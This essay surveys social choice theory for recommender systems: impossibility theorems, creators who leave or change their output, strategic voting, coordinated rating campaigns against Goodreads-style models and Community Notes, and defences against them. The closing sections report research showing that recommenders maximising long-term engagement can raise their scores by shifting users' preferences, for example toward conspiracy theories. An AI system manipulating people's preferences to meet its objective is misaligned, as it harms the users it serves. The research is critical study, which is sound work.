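Collaborative filtering predicts what one person will like from other people's ratings. Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, noticed that this has the same form as Arrow's problem, with many people's preferences going in and a single ranking coming out. They set out four conditions for predicting a user's ratings of titles that the user hasn't rated:

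1. The method works for any set of ratings, and makes a prediction for every title that somebody has rated.
2. If everyone else rates one title above another, the method predicts that the user will too.
3. The predicted order of two titles doesn't depend on other people's ratings of a third title that the user hasn't rated.
4. Changing the scale on which any person gives ratings has no effect on the order.

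If there are more than two unrated titles, the only methods that meet all four conditions copy the preferences of a single other user, turning to someone else only for titles that user hasn't rated. The choice of user can depend on how similar their past ratings are to yours. This user is the counterpart of Arrow's dictator, but the arrangement is much less objectionable when the user is chosen for sharing your taste in films.

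The fourth condition addresses a practical problem, which is that people rate on different scales. One critic scores films out of 100, another gives up to four stars, and a third gives a thumb up or down. Pennock and colleagues also consider a weaker version, in which the order must stay the same when each person's ratings shift up or down by a different amount, or when everyone's ratings are multiplied by the same factor. The only methods that then meet all the conditions use a weighted average of other people's ratings, as several early recommenders did. So even a system that makes recommendations to one person has to assume that a gap of two points means the same thing to different raters, rely on one other person's ratings, or break another of the conditions.

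Breaking one of these conditions is often reasonable here, because a prediction, unlike a collective ranking, can be checked against a correct answer. If someone's tastes run opposite to everyone else's, a method that violates the second condition may predict those tastes better. Following the third can also make predictions less accurate, because opinions of a film that the user hasn't seen can help show which other people have similar tastes. Pennock and colleagues accept that companies may care more about accuracy than about axioms, but reply that tests cover only a limited number of cases, whereas a theorem covers them all.

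Independence is undesirable when users rank one another. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Reputation Systems*, studies cases where the voters are also the options, such as web pages that link to other pages. Independence is unsuitable there because a new page that links to an old one should be able to raise it above a rival. Tennenholtz replaces Arrow's conditions with three others. Roughly, every network should have a ranking, a page with stronger supporters should rank higher, and no page should outrank another without some such reason. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but not all three.

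### A useful rule without a perfect one

Boutilier and colleagues don't think such theorems make aggregation hopeless. They read Arrow's theorem as showing that every rule without a dictator will do something unreasonable for some configuration of preferences, but not how often that configuration arises or how much harm results. A platform can investigate both questions with its own data, much as Skowron and colleagues counted how often each ranking method left some group's demand unmet. Boutilier and colleagues call for simulations and other tools to show what a given social welfare function would do before anybody adopts it.

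I find this convincing as a reply to the claim that no objective can be defended, but it doesn't help people who disagree about what is unreasonable. Boutilier and colleagues themselves ask who should help to shape the function and who should have the final say. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (not the Baum who set out the three decisions) and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's views still requires moral judgement but moves it elsewhere, often out of sight. For example, stretching ratings to a common range determines how much each person's dislike counts, even though it looks like a technical step.

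### Whose preferences count

All these methods rely on data from people who use the platform. Stray and colleagues count non-users among a recommender's stakeholders, along with users, content producers and the platform itself, but non-users leave no clicks, ratings or return visits.

Suppose post b in the twelve-user example spreads a false rumour about four shopkeepers who don't use the app, and harms each of them by the equivalent of 3 approvals. If the platform counts only users, the list a, b, c has the highest total, at 21. Counting the shopkeepers as well lowers that total to 9, and the best list becomes a, c, f, with 20. The result depends heavily on the figure of 3, for which the platform has no data. It could survey shopkeepers, but it would first have to realise that they were affected.

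Boutilier and colleagues suggest adding terms to the social welfare function for effects that no user's own utility includes, such as a penalty when large groups see none of the same news. This doesn't require data from absent people, but somebody has to set the size of the penalty. Such terms can also conflict with fairness to creators, because dividing exposure more evenly might weaken the common ground that a few hugely popular works can give a genre or community.

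Whose interests count (standing) is a separate question from how to measure those interests, as the case of children shows. A platform that maximises total clicks counts a ten-year-old's click as much as an adult's, so it gives children full standing but measures their interests by their impulses. A platform that maximised reflective utility would have to decide whose reflection matters: the child's now, the parents', or that of the adult the child will become. It could give the child's interests full weight without treating the child's choices as the best evidence of them. But if parents answer for the child, their answers may partly reflect their own convenience.

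Some users also have preferences about what other people see. Boutilier and colleagues mention that philosophers have questioned even the principle that unanimous preferences should prevail, and cite Amartya Sen. In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine have one risqué novel between them. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the libertine read it. The libertine would like to read it, but would like it even more if the prude had to. If each decides only what they themselves read, the libertine reads the book, yet both would prefer the prude to read it. A recommender that counted everyone's preferences about everyone else's feed would therefore recommend the novel to the prude, who doesn't want to read it.

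A platform could avoid this by counting harms to other people, such as the shopkeepers' losses, but not mere disapproval of what others read. It would then need a way to tell the two apart, because people who disapprove of a post often say it harms them.

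## Whether an objective survives the reactions of creators, users and manipulators

Designers usually define a ranking objective as if preferences and the stock of posts were fixed. But creators respond to what a platform rewards, users sometimes click or vote to influence the ranking, and what people see can change what they like. A ranking that suits today's posts and preferences may therefore work badly once it has changed them.

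### Creators who leave

In the example of eight users and two creators from Boutilier and colleagues, giving everyone their favourite drives one creator away and leaves three users worse off. They adapted it from *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020), which puts numbers on the losses. That version has six users and three creators, and a creator who reaches fewer than two users in a period leaves. If a small constant in the example is 0.1, the users' utilities are:

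| | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1 and 2 | 2 each | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| User 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| User 5 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| User 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Giving every user their favourite creator produces a total of 10.2 in the first period. Creator 3 reaches only user 6 and leaves, so user 6 gets nothing from then on and the total falls to 8.2. The platform could instead send user 5 to creator 3, and user 3 to creator 2 to replace user 5. Every creator then has two users and stays, and the total is 9.8 in every period, with users 3 and 5 each giving up 0.2 per period. By the end of the second period, the second policy is ahead by 19.6 to 18.4.

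The utilitarian objective still works in this example if the platform adds up utility over time. Mladenov and colleagues maximise total utility while requiring that any creator who gets users gets enough of them to stay on the platform. Finding the exact solution is computationally hard, but an efficient method can guarantee at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best total.

Keeping a creator can also put the whole loss on one user. In a second example, with twelve users, a creator needs ten to stay but is the favourite of only nine. If the creator leaves, none of the nine loses more than 0.1. To keep the creator, the platform has to move one other user to that creator, and that user loses 0.8. This raises the total from 5.4 to 5.5, so a utilitarian would do it, but someone who wanted to minimise the largest individual loss would let the creator go.

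Both calculations require the platform to know how large an audience each creator needs, and creators would have a reason to exaggerate. Creators also lack information. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a creator with a small audience usually can't tell whether nobody wants that kind of work, the work is poor or too many others offer the same thing. Each problem calls for a different response. The platform often knows which problem it is, and could tell creators about unmet demand without revealing anyone's private data.

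Objectives that count clicks or approvals in each period are the most vulnerable to creators leaving. In the earlier example of twelve users and three slots, the list with the most approvals gives the creators of d and e no audience. If those creators leave, the five members of R lose the posts they like, and a fairer rule adopted later can't bring those posts back. Justified representation (JR) and a fair division of exposure tend to keep such creators on the platform, so both may raise total utility in the long run even if they lower it at first.

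### Creators who change what they make

Creators who stay may make something else. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, give an example in which creator 1 can publish one of two items and creator 2 has only one. With labels added for the items, the users' satisfaction levels are:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
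|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz (creator 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Tutorial (creator 1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| News report (creator 2) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose the platform shows each user whichever published item they like best. The tutorial would reach only user 3, while the quiz would reach users 2 and 3, so creator 1 publishes the quiz. Total satisfaction is then 2.0, rather than the 2.6 the tutorial would have produced. User 3 would have loved the tutorial but gets a quiz they like only slightly more than the news report.

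In other cases creators never settle on anything. Suppose two creators each choose one of three topics:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cookery | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Travel | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Two of the three users prefer cookery to football, two prefer travel to cookery, and two prefer football to travel. Whatever topics the creators choose, at least one of them would do better by switching.

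Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz use a case of this form to prove that no recommender can always show something, treat creators fairly and guarantee a stable outcome. Fairness here includes showing equally satisfying items equally often and the most satisfying item more often than the others. A stable outcome is a combination of items from which no creator wants to switch.

They drop the requirement to show something every time. Their "Shapley mediator" shows each item with a probability equal to its average contribution to the highest satisfaction available to the user. If two items are worth a and b to a user, and a is larger, it shows the better one with probability a − b/2, the other with probability b/2, and nothing with probability 1 − a. In the first example, creator 1 now expects 1.6 views from the tutorial and 0.7 from the quiz, so the tutorial is the better choice. If seeing nothing is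 worth zero, users' expected total satisfaction is about 2.1, a little more than before but well short of 2.6, because the system sometimes shows the worse item or none. This could be less of a problem for an app with other things to show than for an endless feed.

In these examples, users see one item at a time. The theorem in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* is more reassuring about longer lists, if its assumptions hold.

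*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary, applies similar reasoning to false and misleading posts. Ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what spreads, and the posts available to everyone gradually change. Experiments that compare individual users, such as Facebook's tests of its 2018 ranking, would largely miss this change. The commentary doesn't measure the effect. The European parties' complaints about Facebook's ranking suggest that it exists but don't show how large it is.

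Scores that software computes from the text alone seem especially easy for creators to game. A creator can learn to write posts that a classifier rates as wise or constructive without winning any reader's approval. Approval from opposing groups is harder to game, which is part of the argument for bridging, but a creator can still earn it by avoiding contested subjects.

### When an honest vote is not the best vote

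Users can also misreport what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, concerns rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter and pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and no voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

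Under the Borda rule, a user can gain by submitting a false ranking. In the earlier example, three users rank the posts P, Q, R and two rank them Q, R, P, so Q wins with 7 points to P's 6. If one of the first three moves Q to last place and submits P, R, Q, then P and Q have 6 points each. P wins if ties go to the older post and P is older.

When people vote by ranking three or more posts, any non-dictatorial rule for choosing the top post will therefore sometimes reward a voter for submitting a false ranking, unless the rule uses chance or the preferences people can have are restricted. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. The Borda voter also had to know roughly how everyone else would vote.

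Restricted preferences can be a realistic assumption. For example, if the platform sets the constructiveness slider shared by the five moderators to their median choice, 0.5, the moderator who wants 0.9 gains nothing by asking for 1, and asking for less than 0.5 would only lower the setting. Counting approvals is also safe from manipulation if users divide posts into ones they like and ones they don't, because a false report can only help a post they dislike or hurt one they like.

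Proportional rules lack this protection, because a user can gain by appearing to like fewer of the shown items than they do. Suppose six users share two slots. All six like x, users 1 to 3 also like y, and users 4 to 6 also like z. Under proportional approval voting (PAV), x and y tie with x and z at 7.5 points, and if the tie goes to the older item and y is older, the platform shows x and y. If user 4 pretends not to like x, x and z score 7 and x and y score 6.5, so the platform shows x and z, both of which user 4 likes.

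Boutilier and colleagues expect most users to do little strategic behaviour, and creators to have stronger reasons to act strategically. Users have the least reason to misstate their wishes when setting up their own feeds, because a false setting mainly affects them.

### Users who rate together

Some users try to influence what others see. On TikTok, people have organised to engage with books by marginalised authors because they think the algorithm suppresses them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

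Fedorova and colleagues model when such a campaign works. Their platform predicts ratings from broad patterns of taste and ignores patterns too weak to be worth learning. It measures a pattern's strength by a singular value of the table of ratings. If each reader likes only one book, each book has its own singular value, whose square is the sum of the book's squared ratings.

Suppose, for example, that 100 popular books each have 20 fans who rate them 5, so each book's squared strength is 20 × 25 = 500. A niche book has four such fans, for a squared strength of 100. If the platform ignores everything below 225, it will recommend popular books to those four readers, who don't want them. Now m fans of popular books each give the niche book a rating of η, although they have no interest in it. The campaign is certain to succeed if

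η < κ

α² < min{σ², η²m + q} − ηA√n

where

- κ is the lowest rating that any fan of popular books gives their own favourite, here 5.
- α² is the platform's cut-off, here 225.
- σ² is the squared strength of the weakest popular pattern, here 500.
- q is the sum of the squared ratings from the niche book's real fans, here 100.
- n is the number of popular books, here 100.
- A is the largest total rating that the participants give to any one popular book.

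If 100 people, one fan of each popular book, all rate the niche book 3, the right-hand side of the second condition is 500 − 3 × 5 × 10 = 350. That is above 225, so the algorithm starts recommending the niche book to its fans. The participants still get their own favourites because 3 is less than 5. With only ten participants, the right-hand side is 190 − 150 = 40, which is too low. The conditions also fail if all 100 participants are fans of the same five popular books, so a campaign needs people with varied tastes.

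Surprisingly, the platform gains too. Its recommendations become more accurate, and total engagement rises by 3 × 100 = 300. But this rise follows directly from how the model defines engagement, and it consists entirely of interactions with a book the participants don't want. A company that treated engagement as a measure of value would count the rise as a benefit to the participants.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people list and rate books. They trained a language model on 85,238 users' histories to choose two of four books for a reader. For ten little-known authors, the original model recommended the right book to between 7% and 58% of the readers who wanted it. After the campaign, the range was 90% to 100%, and overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%. But the campaign involved 80% of the readers of popular books, far more than a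 real one is likely to attract, and each author had only 10 to 26 interested readers in the test. The researchers expect smaller campaigns to work as well but did not test any.

These participants wanted to help other readers. A campaign to promote propaganda would produce similar ratings, so the platform can't judge a campaign by its coordination alone.

### Coordinated ratings in Community Notes

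Bridging offers some protection against campaigns, because a note on X needs support from raters with different viewpoints. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) showed the limits of this protection in *Gaming Consensus* by testing the core scoring formula on past data. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could have crossed the publication threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. In rare cases, a "not helpful" rating could raise a note's score, which is the reverse of Laprevotte's finding that a favourable rating can lower a score.

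The figure is for the formula alone, without X's other defences against abuse. It also leaves out the ratings a note attracts once it is visible, which may lead to a bad note being hidden again. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and X has since added a safeguard they developed. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings from people whom X asked to rate, and blocks the note if the new score differs too much from the score based on all ratings.

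Another approach is to change the formula. The current one adjusts for raters' viewpoints, then gives all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving more influence to raters whose adjusted ratings fit the quality estimates that emerge from everyone's ratings. In a test on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election, the new model needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to match the current one's accuracy on notes with many ratings. In simulated attacks, coordinated raters moved the scores of targeted notes substantially less than under the current model.

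Since there is no agreed record of which notes are good, Goyal and colleagues judge the model partly by how quickly its estimates settle. An estimate could settle quickly and still be wrong if most raters share a mistake. Their theoretical argument covers only naive attacks, so attackers who adapt to the new weights might do better.

### When the platform changes what people want

A recommender can also raise its score by changing users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content for them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than those with mild ones. A system that maximises long-term engagement is therefore rewarded for moving users towards such preferences, even if no engineer intends it.

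Suppose someone with a mild interest in several subjects spends 5 minutes a day on an app. If the app shows only football, they spend 4 minutes a day for ten days, then become a keen fan and spend 8. Showing only football loses the app 10 minutes over the first ten days but gains it 50 over thirty days (200 minutes instead of 150). Measurements taken after the first ten days would show a satisfied football fan.

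Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever is convenient to like. They scored users' choices in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| What the system maximised | Score by preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
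|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term sum of all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised long-term engagement does best in the first column and worst in the other two. The system in the last row does much better in those two, as expected, since its objective included those scores. Its engagement is almost 30% lower than the second row's, though the researchers call the loss slight. They designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement, and noted that nobody had yet measured how often real recommenders do this. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists. This shows that a feed can have lasting effects on what users choose, but not that those effects helped X's algorithm meet its objective.

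### Which version of a person should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways to evaluate a system when preferences change. One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth 100 to him as he then is. If leaving him alone is worth 0, ten rounds of conspiracy theories score as follows:

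| Whose preferences count | Score |
|---|---|
| Bob's in each round | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| Bob's at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 |
| Bob's if the system had left him alone | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 |

Using final preferences has some appeal because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But it gives the system the most freedom to manipulate, since Bob's earlier objection no longer counts and even a single exposure scores 100.

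Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but if he had started out as a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to revive his interest if he lost it. A system that serves initial preferences can also still change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he is unhappy.

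Uninfluenced preferences are the ones a person would have had without the system. Judging by them allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet without it. It also gives no credit for changes that only the system could have brought about, such as what Ellie House learned about herself from Netflix's recommendations. These preferences are hard to observe. In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a substitute, but people without a recommender don't choose what to read at random.

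A policy passes a stricter test only if every version of the person the system could produce would like the policy at least as much as having no system. For Bob, only leaving him alone passes this test. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight approaches either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

They also show that the right benchmark can depend on facts outside the model. Bob's numbers could equally describe someone who finds classical music a chore until they have heard enough to love it. Most people would welcome that change, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the later preferences deserve more weight.

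There is also no safe period over which to maximise. A system that maximises over only one step will recommend clickbait, because its objective leaves out the later loss of trust. A longer period corrects this but lets the system raise its score by changing people's preferences. For a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preference, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system maximising over a long enough period will always cause the change if the person's average satisfaction would be higher after it. This is a problem for the argument that companies should maximise retention instead of clicks.

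Long-term engagement is therefore the objective most exposed to changes in preferences, but such changes can affect the others too. A platform can satisfy JR by changing users' tastes instead of the list. If two of R's five members come to like post a, only three still like nothing on the list a, b, c, which is below the threshold of four. Reflective utility depends on whether users reflect before or after their preferences change, and users who choose their own objective may choose differently after months with a particular feed.

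Bridging has a different difficulty, because its supporters hope it will change people. If a reader starts out wanting attacks on the other party and comes to dislike such attacks, bridging has served them badly judged by their initial preferences but well judged by their final ones. Supporters therefore can't use initial preferences as the standard and have to argue that lower hostility is good even for readers who did not ask for it.
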